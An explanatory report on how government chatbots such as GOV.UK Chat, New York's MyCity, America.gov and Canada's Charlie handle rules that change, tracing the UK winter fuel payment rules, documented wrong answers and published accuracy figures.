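# When Public-Service Chatbots Explain Rules That Keep Changing

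## How government chatbots answer questions about changing rules

A government chatbot is a program that answers the public's questions about official rules in everyday language. People might ask whether they qualify for a benefit, how much tax they owe, or which licence a new café needs. Agencies offer chatbots on websites and in phone apps, partly to save people from searching through guidance (an agency's plain-language account of a rule) and partly to reduce phone calls.

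Government chatbots are already heavily used. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models answer civic questions, cites more than 70 million chatbot interactions across the US Internal Revenue Service, Social Security Administration and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some US states are adding chatbots to answer questions about who can get Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. The British government formally launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. According to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), it answers from more than 80,000 pages of GOV.UK, the central government website, and the government hopes it will reduce demand on helplines that receive over 100,000 calls a day.

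Many of the rules that government chatbots explain change every year, and some change more often. A chatbot that gave correct answers in March can give wrong ones in April even if nobody has altered it, and the work needed to correct it depends on its design.

### One payment, three rules

The rules for the UK's winter fuel payment are a good example to trace by date because they changed twice in two years in England and Wales.

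The Winter Fuel Payment began in 1997 as help with heating bills for people over State Pension age. Nearly all of them received it through the winter of 2023-24, when there were 10.6 million recipients (*Winter Fuel Payment statistics for winter 2024 to 2025*, 2025). On 29 July 2024 (*Pension Credit applications and awards*, 2026), the government announced that it would pay only pensioners who received Pension Credit, a top-up for those on low incomes, or a similar benefit. The Secretary of State signed *The Social Fund Winter Fuel Payment Regulations 2024* (2024) and laid them before Parliament on 22 August, and they came into force on 16 September. The number of recipients fell to 1.3 million.

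The announcement did not change the law, and the regulations took effect only on 16 September 2024, three and a half weeks after they were signed. That day is their effective date, the day from which a rule applies. The "qualifying week" matters more to the pensioner, because her eligibility under *The Social Fund Winter Fuel Payment Regulations 2024* depends on her circumstances in that week, which in 2024 also began on 16 September. Somebody who asked on 1 September 2024 about the coming winter therefore needed a rule that was not yet in force. The same rule is needed to answer a question today about a refused claim from that winter, although it has since been superseded, meaning that it no longer applies to new cases. The as-of date is the date for which one has to look up the law. It is usually the date of the events in the question, which may differ from the day the question is asked.

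The government later amended the 2024 Regulations to correct minor errors in their list of revoked laws, according to the amendment's *Explanatory Note*. Nobody gained or lost a payment as a result. Anyone who treats every amendment as a change to the public's entitlements will therefore raise some false alarms.

In June 2025 the government decided to pay everyone over pension age again from winter 2025-26, and to recover the money through the tax system from people with incomes above £35,000. GOV.UK's editors changed the public page before ministers changed the law. A copy of *Winter Fuel Payment* from that stage already has the new rule, with the details to follow "by the end of June 2025". It also gives the amount as either £200 or £300, but under the regulations that followed, two people under 80 who share a home and receive no qualifying benefit get £100 each.

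Ministers made and laid the *Social Fund Winter Fuel Payment Regulations 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025) on 22 August 2025, a year to the day after the 2024 Regulations. The new regulations came into force on 15 September and revoked the old ones, according to *Winter fuel payments* (2025) from ACCA, an accountants' association. They dealt only with paying the money out. Taking it back needed a Finance Act, according to *The Social Fund Winter Fuel Payment Regulations 2025 No.969* from the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights.

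The charge that recovers Winter Fuel Payments took effect before it became law. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, collects it. The government's policy paper *Winter Fuel Payments charge* (2025), published on 26 November 2025, gives an effective date of 6 April 2025, more than seven months earlier. Pensioners received their payments in November and December, but the charge, in section 57 of the *Finance Act 2026* (2026), became law only on 18 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Royal Assent* (2026). Accountants were explaining the charge to clients before then, and ICAEW's *How 2025 winter fuel payments will be taxed* cites it as clause 55 of a Bill still in Parliament. If someone asked a chatbot in January 2026 whether they would have to pay the money back, the accurate answer was "yes, if Parliament passes the Bill". HMRC began the recovery in April 2026 and expected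 almost two million people to repay, according to its *Pensioners urged to be alert to Winter Fuel Payment scams* (2026).

A government chatbot might be asked whether a woman born in 1950, who lives alone in Leeds on a pension of £40,000 and receives no benefits, gets a winter fuel payment.

| Winter | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 2023-24 | Yes, and she keeps it |
| 2024-25 | No, because she receives no qualifying benefit |
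| 2025-26 | Yes, £200, but HMRC takes it back through her tax |

The older answers are still useful. *ADM Chapter L5*, from the manual that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) writes for its decision makers, keeps both recent versions of the guidance. A note on the older version tells staff to use it only for claims and appeals between 16 September 2024 and 16 September 2025. The newer version applies from 15 September 2025, so both appear to apply on that day, the first of the qualifying week. The regulations do not overlap, because the new ones revoked the old ones on 15 September.

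The Winter Fuel Payment rule for winter 2026-27 is the same as the year before, but the dates have changed. According to GOV.UK's guide *Winter Fuel Payment*, as it stood in September 2026, a claimant must have been born on or before 27 June 1960, and the qualifying week runs from 21 to 27 September. The previous year's cut-off for date of birth was 22 September 1959.

### Four designs

In the oldest kind of chatbot, officials rather than an AI write the replies. The program matches the user's question to one it recognises and returns the stored reply. When a rule changes, someone has to find and rewrite every reply that mentions it, including those filed under other subjects. In 2024-25, for instance, a script about Pension Credit might well have mentioned that the benefit could also qualify people for a winter fuel payment. The main attraction of a scripted chatbot is that officials know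 exactly what replies it will give, but it will keep giving them until someone edits them.

A language model, the AI system that writes the answers in newer chatbots, can also answer without documents, using only what it learned from a large body of text during training. That text ends at a certain date, the training cutoff. An agency cannot directly edit what the model has learned about heating payments, but it can wait for a newer model, pay for more training, or add the new rule to the standing instructions that accompany each question. Even a short gap between the model and a rule change can matter. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the government's description of its own system, published in October 2025 for a trial with up to 2,000 users, lists a model whose identifier is dated 14 May 2025, a few weeks before the government restored the heating payment. Without documents or added instructions,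 the most recent rule that model could have given was the one for 2024-25.

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval, which means it finds relevant documents when a user asks a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. It searches an index, its own searchable copy of the official pages, which contains roughly 100,000 pages split at their headings into about 700,000 passages. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to each question, picks the passages whose numbers are closest, and passes them to the model with an instruction to ignore what it learned in training. Another pass through a language model then checks the draft answer before the user sees it.

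When a rule changes, a chatbot that uses retrieval doesn't need a new model, but staff have to rewrite the official page and the index has to take in the new text. At GOV.UK, an automatic message triggers the index update whenever an editor publishes or updates a page. Instructing the model to ignore its training doesn't guarantee that it will, so old knowledge can still affect an answer, particularly where the retrieved passages are incomplete.

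With live web search, the model searches the open web instead of a fixed index. It writes its own queries, opens some of the results and answers from what it finds. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it could make three rounds of queries and retrieve ten pages. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can work this way, and many people ask them about tax and benefits instead of using an official chatbot. The agency can update only its own page and can't control which page the model reads. For example, a search might find Money Guide's *Winter Fuel Payment rules confirmed for winter 2026/27*, which, despite its title, gives the 2024-25 rule that pensioners need Pension Credit or a similar benefit to receive the payment.

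A model with web search may also not use it. Across the ten models in the same tests, the share of questions on which the model searched ranged from 13.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 99.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 Chat's search rate was 62 percentage points lower on federal questions than on municipal ones, so it was most likely to answer from memory when asked about national rules. The person asking may not be able to tell whether the model searched.

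Real systems mix these designs. For example, GOV.UK Chat sorts each question into preset categories that determine what kind of response it gives before retrieving any information.

### Where an answer goes out of date

There are five places where a superseded rule can get into an answer:

1. The model's memory, if training ended before the change and the system lets the model answer without documents.
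2. The official page, if the guidance lags behind the law, or runs ahead of it as GOV.UK's did in June 2025.
3. The index, if it still holds an old copy of a page that the agency has since rewritten.
4. The choice of version, if the index holds both the old rule and the new one and the system picks the wrong one for the as-of date.
5. A stored reply, whether an official wrote it as a script or the system saved an earlier answer to use again.

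An old copy of GOV.UK's page *Eligibility* lists Pension Credit or one of six other benefits as a requirement, which was accurate for winter 2024-25. A chatbot whose index still held that copy in November 2025 would have wrongly told most of the country's pensioners that they were ineligible, with a link to an official source below the answer.

Choosing the current version of a rule is hard because old pages are not always marked as outdated. For a period, HMRC will double its deductions to collect for two winters at once, at about £33 a month. The policy paper of November 2025 puts this period in the tax year that starts in April 2027, but GOV.UK's current guidance, in the part of *Winter Fuel Payment* about incomes over £35,000, has the doubling start in January 2027. Both pages are on GOV.UK, and the older one has no note that the timetable has changed. A system that retrieved only the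 policy paper would give a pensioner the wrong month for a change in her take-home income.

Distinguishing the five is useful because they need different fixes. Rewriting the official page does not change a scripted answer, and even a new model will accurately summarise an outdated copy in the index.

### Wrong answers with other causes

Many wrong answers have nothing to do with rule changes. In May 2026, LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat by posing as a pensioner with a £33,000 pension and asking whether the heating payment had to be returned. The chatbot said it did not, without asking about other income. That answer is right for someone with no other income, but the charge depends on total income, and a pensioner who also received £3,000 in rent would be above the threshold. The chatbot also told LITRG that a person who gave a house to a sister would owe no capital gains tax, without explaining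 the decades-old principle that tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

Chatbots can also give wrong answers by misreading the passages they retrieve. According to the current guide, a partner's income does not count towards the £35,000, but a model could retrieve that rule and still add two pensions together.

The new winter fuel rule leaves more room for both kinds of mistake than the old ones did. *The Social Fund Winter Fuel Payments Regulations 2025* (2025), a letter from the Social Security Advisory Committee, which scrutinises benefit regulations, describes the 2024 scheme as "narrowly targeted but still simple" and the new one as needlessly complex for the sums involved. In 2024-25, a chatbot could give most pensioners the right answer by asking whether they received one of a handful of benefits. Now it also needs their total income, and it has to know their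 age and who they live with to state the amount.

It can be hard to tell from a chatbot's reply alone whether it used a superseded rule or misapplied the current one. The reply about the £33,000 pension, "No, you do not need to give it back", would have been correct in the winter of 2023-24, when nobody had to give the money back. But the chatbot went on to suggest checking whether the user's income was over the threshold, which shows that it had the current rule and applied it to only some of the facts. Without that suggestion, only a record of the passages it retrieved could have shown which error it had made.

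## Documented cases of wrong advice

New York City ran the government chatbot whose mistakes are best documented. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services, to save business owners from searching through the rules. In its launch announcement, the administration promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Microsoft's Azure AI service generated each reply as the question came in, so city staff did not review answers before business owners saw them.

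Five months later, reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it questions that landlords and employers might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published on 29 March 2024, describes answers that would have led a business to break the law. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported more errors in response to questions posed on 3 April, and Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024) gives the results of the magazine's own test two days later.

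Six of the wrong answers concern rules that can be dated, at least roughly:

| The chatbot's answer | The actual rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can take a cut of workers' tips | They can't, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage | The 1960s |
| Landlords can refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers | They can't, except in some small buildings where the landlord or family lives | 2008 |
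| Shops and restaurants can refuse cash | They must accept it | 19 November 2020 |
| The minimum wage is $15 an hour | It is $16 | 1 January 2024 |
| A business need not post the full price, including any card surcharge, before checkout | It must | February 2024 |
| Businesses can put their rubbish in black bags | The rubbish must go in bins | 1 March 2024, for the last businesses covered |

The voucher date comes from the city's own website, as Quartz pointed out, and the cash date from the city's consumer protection policies.

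The chatbot made other mistakes. When Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, tried it after hearing from The Markup, it replied that a landlord could lock out a tenant and charge any rent. It suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which a federal rule forbids, and that an employer could fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment. It also told the Associated Press that a restaurant could serve rat-bitten cheese if it informed customers.

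These tests can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the reporters chose the questions and wrote up the answers that were wrong. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given accurate answers to thousands of people, which may well be true. It's hard to know whether anyone acted on the bad answers. But the head of a restaurant trade group told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies, so at least one person outside the newsrooms had encountered them.

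The Markup tested the voucher question more carefully than the rest. The chatbot had once told a Markup reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers. Ten Markup staff then asked the same question separately, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the ten conversations were independent, a chatbot that was right a quarter of the time would give ten wrong answers in a row only about one time in eighteen. So the chatbot was probably wrong on this question most of the time.

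### Which of the errors came from changed rules

A rule change is unlikely to explain the first three answers in the table. The voucher law was 15 years old when the chatbot launched, and the cash law was almost three. The city's website described both laws correctly. Even a model answering only from memory would have been trained on a lot of text written after the voucher law took effect.

A more plausible explanation is that the chatbot gave the general American answer to a question about New York. Federal law doesn't require private landlords to accept vouchers or shops to accept cash, and in much of the country neither has to. A model that answers from its training text tends to give the rule that most of that text describes, which for a local question is often the rule from somewhere else. This doesn't explain the answers on tips and funeral prices, which were wrong everywhere in the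 United States.

The chatbot often seems to have answered from its training data rather than from retrieved documents. The page had instructions to verify answers with the links provided, but The Markup found that the chatbot often gave no links. Microsoft told the Associated Press it was working with city staff to make the outputs "accurate and grounded on the city's official documentation". An answer is grounded if the documents the system retrieved support all its statements, even if those documents are out of date. The voucher and cash answers were the opposite of the rules on the city's current pages, so they can't have been grounded in those pages.

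The minimum wage answer is different because it was correct when the chatbot launched. The $15 figure became wrong when the minimum wage changed on 1 January 2024, and the chatbot still gave it to Entrepreneur on 5 April, 95 days later. The update delay, meaning the time between a rule's effective date and the first answer that follows it, was therefore more than three months for a number that every employer in the city needs.

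Even this case has another possible explanation. When the minimum wage in the city rose to $16, the minimum in most of the rest of New York State rose to $15, so the chatbot could in principle have given the current rate for Buffalo. That seems less likely, because the city's business pages are about the city, where $15 had been the standard figure for years, and the model's memory would also have favored the city's old rate. The chatbot very probably gave a superseded rule. Outsiders could not tell where the figure came from, because the model's memory, an unrevised city page and an old copy in the index would all have produced the same $15.

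The chatbot's wrong answer about card surcharges may not have come from an outdated rule. Entrepreneur had chosen to ask about rules that changed that year, and the chatbot answered "no" where a law from February had made the correct answer "yes". But the chatbot also denied many other duties, answering that landlords needn't take vouchers, shops needn't take cash and employers needn't tell staff about schedule changes. New rules for businesses are mostly new duties, so a chatbot that tends to deny duties will seem out of date whenever someone asks about a recent one, even if it has never encountered the older rule. New York's highest court had also interpreted the previous surcharge law in 2018 as requiring shops to post the full card price, so the "no" may have been wrong even before February.

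The same doubt applies to the chatbot's answer about rubbish bags. New York businesses had put black bags on the pavement for decades, and the city's new bin requirement reached the last of them only a month before the test. The answer fits the old rule exactly, but it also fits the chatbot's general leniency. Businesses may still use black bags if they put them inside a bin, so whether the answer was wrong depends largely on how the tester worded the question. In the same test, the chatbot said that businesses don't have to compost, which contradicted another of the city's recent waste initiatives.

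One wrong answer very probably stated a superseded rule, and two others might have. The three that drew the most attention almost certainly did not, because the laws they concerned were so old.

### Repairs and closure

Adams kept the chatbot online. At a press conference on 2 April, he said City Hall had passed the newsrooms' findings to the chatbot's staff so they could fix the problems, and predicted that New York would end up with the best chatbot system in the world.

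The first visible fix was to the text around the chatbot. A small note on the page had warned that the program might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, the city replaced this with a more prominent notice that described the chatbot as "a beta product" and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Whoever rewrote the page had apparently not given the chatbot the new text. An agency has the same problem on a larger scale with any changed rule, because the official page can be right while the chatbot beside it is wrong, and the user has to notice the difference.

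The chatbot's answers also changed. A tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and posted a screenshot of the flat "no" he received. When The Markup asked the same question twice in identical words, it got two replies that differed drastically from his, one of which included a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a lawyer.

By 5 April the chatbot gave corrected answers to some of The Markup's questions, but it still told Entrepreneur that store owners could go cashless, a week after The Markup had published that mistake. The Markup's published example was about a restaurant and Entrepreneur's was about stores, so staff may have corrected the answers to particular questions without fixing the underlying cause. Fixing answers one at a time works poorly for rules that change every year, because someone has to find each wrong answer first.

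The city later seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and it made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. Both steps reduce the number of wrong answers, the first because the chatbot answers fewer questions.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project in early 2026. At a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) puts the cost of building the chatbot's foundations alone at nearly $600,000 and says the cost of maintaining it was unclear. A member of the mayor's transition team had read the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and put up a notice that the "beta test has ended".

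### Voting rules in early 2024

Two months before the MyCity investigation appeared, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University to test five general-purpose models (GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama 2 and Mixtral) on questions voters might ask. None was a government chatbot, but people were already using such models to find out how to vote. The testers sent each question to all five at once through the models' developer interfaces, then rated the replies. Burke (2024) reported in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* that they judged more than half of the replies inaccurate, including nearly two-thirds of Gemini's, and 40% of all replies harmful.

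One question was about a rule that had changed. Nevada has allowed voters to register on election day since 2019, but four of the five models answered that registration would close weeks earlier.

All five models were trained on text written after 2019, so the training cutoff doesn't explain the wrong advice. Their training data would have included the new Nevada rule along with many years of pages describing the old one. Training doesn't reliably teach a model that a newer page cancels an older one, so a model can repeat a superseded rule years after being trained on its replacement.

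The Nevada answer is ambiguous in the same way as the $15 minimum wage. The models may have repeated Nevada's old deadline, or they may have had little information about Nevada and given the rule common elsewhere, since many other states close registration weeks before an election. The published figures don't show which happened, because the testers' "harmful" category combined outdated information with other kinds of inaccuracy.

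Some other errors plainly had nothing to do with old rules. Llama 2 told users that Californians could vote by text message through a service called Vote by Text. No such service exists, and California does not allow voting by text. Gemini replied that there was no voting precinct with the code 19121, which is the ZIP code of a neighbourhood in Philadelphia.

Meta, which makes Llama, called the results "meaningless" because people don't normally use its models through the developer interface. That is a fair objection to the headline percentages, since a consumer app may add its own instructions or send people to an official site. It is a weaker objection to the Nevada results, which matter because they show what the models produced without those additions, and models from four companies made the same mistake.

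The test is now mainly of historical interest because all five models are obsolete and the main assistants can search the web for the current rule. But some of the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested still often answered without searching.

### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for the whole federal government, on 29 September 2026. It answers questions on topics such as replacing a Social Security card, comparing Medicare plans and registering a business. According to the site, it turns "29,000 websites into one". The General Services Administration operates it, and the National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and engineers, built it, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok models.

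The White House promised in a press release that the answers would be up to date, and the site says that every answer comes from official government websites, with links to the sources. But official websites also contain old pages, so answers drawn from them can still be out of date. The site encourages users to be specific about "your dates, state, and circumstances", which is good advice where rules change because it gives the chatbot the date for which the user needs the rules.

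The chatbot refuses some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. When Scribner tried one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the chatbot first said that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described some methods that families use. A user could easily read that description as advice.

Most reporters who tried America.gov in its first days asked about politics, so their coverage gives little evidence of how well it handles changing rules. Gounder (2026) tested it more systematically on health for CBS News, asking 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports both right and wrong answers. The site's health answers cite federal health agencies, including some whose pages have changed considerably.

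The best-known change was in November 2025, to a page about vaccines and autism on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The page used to say that no links had been found between vaccine ingredients and autism. The new version says that "Vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. CDC officials told CBS that political appointees had made the edit without input from the relevant staff. The rest of the page contradicts its heading, which KFF Health News reported is still "Vaccines do not cause Autism". An asterisk on the heading leads to a note that the phrase remains only because of an agreement with a senator, Bill Cassidy.

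A chatbot that answers only from official sources has no good way to handle a page like that, because it could cite the page for either answer. A system that splits pages into passages might retrieve the heading without the text below it, or the text without the heading, so two users could get opposite answers that link to the same page.

It also shows that the usual remedy for outdated answers, preferring the newest official version, doesn't always work. It works for a minimum wage, because current law sets the wage. But whether vaccines cause autism doesn't depend on what the CDC's website says this year, and in this case the older wording was the accurate one.

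*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) includes a launch-day answer from America.gov whose official source is hard to date. At an August event about vaccination schedules, President Trump had claimed that the United States was requiring 72 injections for children. America.gov replied that there was no such requirement and that CDC materials "have described" protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two. The correction stands, but a parent who wants to know what the CDC recommends today can't tell from "have described" whether the 14 diseases are on the current schedule or an earlier one.

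A changed or self-contradictory official page could therefore cause a chatbot to give a wrong answer. But for the two MyCity errors that reporters checked against the city's website, the page was correct.

America.gov also gave different answers to the same question within hours. On the morning of the launch, it answered a question about grocery prices with official statistics. It refused to answer that afternoon, but by the evening it was answering such questions again. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the next morning it declined to tell some Axios staff who had won the 2020 election, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. A former federal technology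 official told Lotz that the cause could be innocent. The question may be so close to the model's limit for political topics that chance determines whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also respond differently, or the system may be reusing saved replies, which America.gov says it can keep for up to two hours.

These were political questions, and no rule had changed, but the case is relevant to anyone diagnosing a wrong answer. Suppose a tester gets last year's Medicare premium from America.gov in the morning and this year's in the afternoon. The index may have been updated in between, a saved answer may have expired, the other model may have answered, or the first reply may have been a chance error. Saved answers would do limited damage, since a two-hour delay is trivial compared with MyCity's three months.

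### Why so few cases are on record

The $15 minimum wage is the clearest published case of a government chatbot giving an outdated rule, and there are few others. The small number of published cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are unusually hard for outsiders to detect.

Outdated answers are hard to spot, partly because they don't look like errors. Anyone can tell that a chatbot is wrong when it says it is fine to serve rat-bitten cheese, but last year's minimum wage looks reasonable and may even match what the user half remembers. People ask a chatbot about a rule because they don't know it, so they are unlikely to notice that the answer is out of date.

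Journalists and researchers know more, but they usually check an answer only against the current law. Once they find that it is wrong, they have little reason to look up whether it was right two years ago. They also tend to test important rules, such as those on discrimination and tips, and many of these are old. Entrepreneur instead asked about that year's changes, and two of the three errors it described involve rules that had changed within the previous four months.

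Timing makes these errors even harder to document, because they exist only between the date a rule takes effect and the date the chatbot is fixed. MyCity's minimum wage answer would have passed a test in December 2023, or after someone had fixed it. Outsiders can't check the chatbot's past answers unless somebody saved them. New York said it would delete MyCity's user data within 30 days, apart from its reviews of questions to improve the answers, and the chatbot is now gone.

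Scripted chatbots are easier to investigate than those that use language models. Los Angeles told the Associated Press that its chatbots don't use large language models and that the city closely curates their content. If a scripted chatbot states an outdated rule, someone can find the stored reply and see when an official last edited it. With a language model, there may be no stored reply, and the operator holds any record of what the system retrieved.

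An outside tester can do better than most have so far by choosing a rule whose old version gives an answer that no other current rule would give, asking about it several times both before and after the effective date, and saving the replies and their links. The UK's winter fuel payment would have been a good test in the autumn of 2025. If a chatbot had told a pensioner with an income of £20,000 that she would get nothing because she didn't receive Pension Credit, that answer would almost certainly have come from the previous winter's rule.

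## How accurate the chatbots are, and how much rule changes matter

The newsroom tests of MyCity showed that a government chatbot could be badly wrong, but not how often. Measuring that requires fixing the questions in advance and counting all the answers, including the correct ones. Auditors, agencies and researchers have done this for several systems, with results from 15% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from how they chose the questions and scored the answers. None of these tests directly measured how often a chatbot gives an outdated rule, so any estimate of the effect of rule changes has to be inferred from work designed for other purposes.

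### Charlie, the Canadian tax chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects federal taxes and pays many benefits, launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) described it as scripted. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reported that by late 2025 people had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions and it had cost over 18 million Canadian dollars.

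In 2025, federal auditors asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual tax, benefits and business tax. Charlie got two right, while other public AI tools got five right, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Newspapers reported that the chatbot was wrong most of the time.

Six questions are too few to establish that. For two right answers out of six, the exact 95% interval (the range of true accuracy rates that fit the result by the usual statistical standard) runs from about 4% to 78%. The CRA had told Parliament that at one stage Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" was 70%. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time would get two or fewer out of six in about one test in fourteen, which is unlikely, but not enough to rule out that accuracy. These calculations also assume that the six questions were a random sample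 of what taxpayers ask, and they weren't.

The comparison with the other tools is also weaker than it looks. The other tools correctly answered at least three questions that Charlie got wrong. If Charlie and the other tools had been equally likely to do better on each of those three, Charlie would have done worse on all three by chance one time in eight.

The explanation for Charlie's failures is the better evidence against it. A member of Parliament asked the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, how a specialised government tool could do worse than one that anyone can use. She replied that the CRA had given Charlie only general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. Timely updates would not have fixed this gap in coverage, because Charlie had no script on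 business questions to update.

The auditors tested the CRA's phone agents much more thoroughly, with 167 calls between February and May 2025. On general questions about individual tax, the agents were right 17% of the time, compared with 56% on benefits and 54% on business tax. Charlie's 33% combines all three subjects, so comparing it with the agents' 17% on individual tax doesn't show that Charlie was more accurate.

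The agents' scores also depended heavily on who assessed the calls. When the auditors reviewed recordings of real calls instead of placing their own, they judged 50% of the answers to general questions about individual tax to be accurate. That figure probably rests on only about ten calls, since they sampled 51 recordings on individual tax and roughly a fifth of all calls are general. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* reports that the agency's own evaluators put accuracy on general questions at 94% in 2025, across all subjects and more than 42,000 evaluations. The auditors checked a sample of such evaluations and found that the evaluators had missed errors. One evaluator had marked a call as accurate after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

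The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) rebuilt its chatbot, Charlie, with generative AI in November 2025 and told Parliament that testing before the release had suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". It added that it could not determine exactly how many of the public's questions the new version had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but if the rate is about 90%, a random sample of 400 transcripts would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. The rate matters because Charlie took more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the CRA's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). At 90% accuracy, about 65,000 of the answers would have been wrong.

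The only outside check of the new version so far consisted of nine test conversations by the tax expert Joseph Devaney, who found one plainly wrong response, according to *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?* If the other eight count as right, the 95% interval for the chatbot's accuracy runs from 52% to nearly 100%, so the result is consistent with both the agency's 90% figure and 60%. The chatbot also gave some incomplete answers and had trouble with vague prompts, for instance about reporting bare trusts (arrangements in which one person holds property in name only for another). The CRA waived that reporting requirement for the 2023 and 2024 tax years, so a question about it is hard to answer without knowing the year.

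### Governments scoring their own systems

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, has published more about its testing than most agencies. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The post draws on two public pilots. In one, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and staff reviewed and scored 1,084 of the answers. In the other, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 of them.

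Subject experts scored answers alongside automated tools, including an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. According to GDS, many of the answers marked inaccurate had addressed only part of the question. This demanding standard makes the 90% more impressive than it would be if graders had only looked for false statements.

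The standard is lenient in one respect, though, because it doesn't test whether GOV.UK itself is up to date. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the system, including factual accuracy, completeness and groundedness, and the facts are checked against GOV.UK. A chatbot that repeated the heating payment amounts from GOV.UK's June 2025 page would have scored as accurate, even though those amounts turned out to be wrong for many couples.

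GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS raised that rate by having the chatbot ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. Leaving a question unanswered does less harm than answering it wrongly, because a person who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

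LITRG got less favourable results when it asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. It described three answers in detail. Asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly said that the threshold for savings income was £10,000, and added that other circumstances might still require a return. Another answer, about giving a house to a sister, was wrong and could have left somebody with an unexpected capital gains tax bill.

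The answer about the £33,000 pension used the current rule, so a faster update to the index would not have changed it. LITRG worried that people would read the opening "No" and stop before the advice to check their income. A grader could reasonably mark such an answer correct or incorrect.

LITRG said its tests suggested a lower accuracy than the official 90%, but noted that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It did not publish a count of right and wrong answers, so its results cannot be directly compared with the government's rate. Both could be right, because GDS's average includes questions about passports and childcare, and tax questions may be harder.

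Canada has a second chatbot, AI Answers, which draws on websites from across the federal government. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which built it, reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. These figures count all answers without errors, and they are higher than GOV.UK Chat's. In the second trial, graders also recorded which answers were fully correct and useful, and only 80.5% were. The British standard for "accurate" seems closer to this stricter category, so the two governments' headline figures don't show which chatbot is better.

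The second trial of AI Answers also came close to a live test of changing rules, because the government announced its budget during the trial, on 4 November 2025. Within the hour, staff gave the chatbot special instructions for budget questions, and they tested it as soon as the budget pages went up. They report that every question from the public about the announcement got a clear and accurate answer, but they don't say how many questions there were. A budget is also easier to prepare for than most rule changes because its date is known in advance, and a routine change to a threshold may not get the same attention.

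In the third trial, employment department staff who were grading the answers found outdated information on their own website about how to submit forms. Graders who assumed the website was correct would have missed this.

Some agencies have no usable accuracy figure. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the inspector general overseeing the US Internal Revenue Service found the agency's chatbot data too unreliable to show whether the chatbots were working well. Cohn (2026) points out in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns.

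### Food assistance and the missing facts

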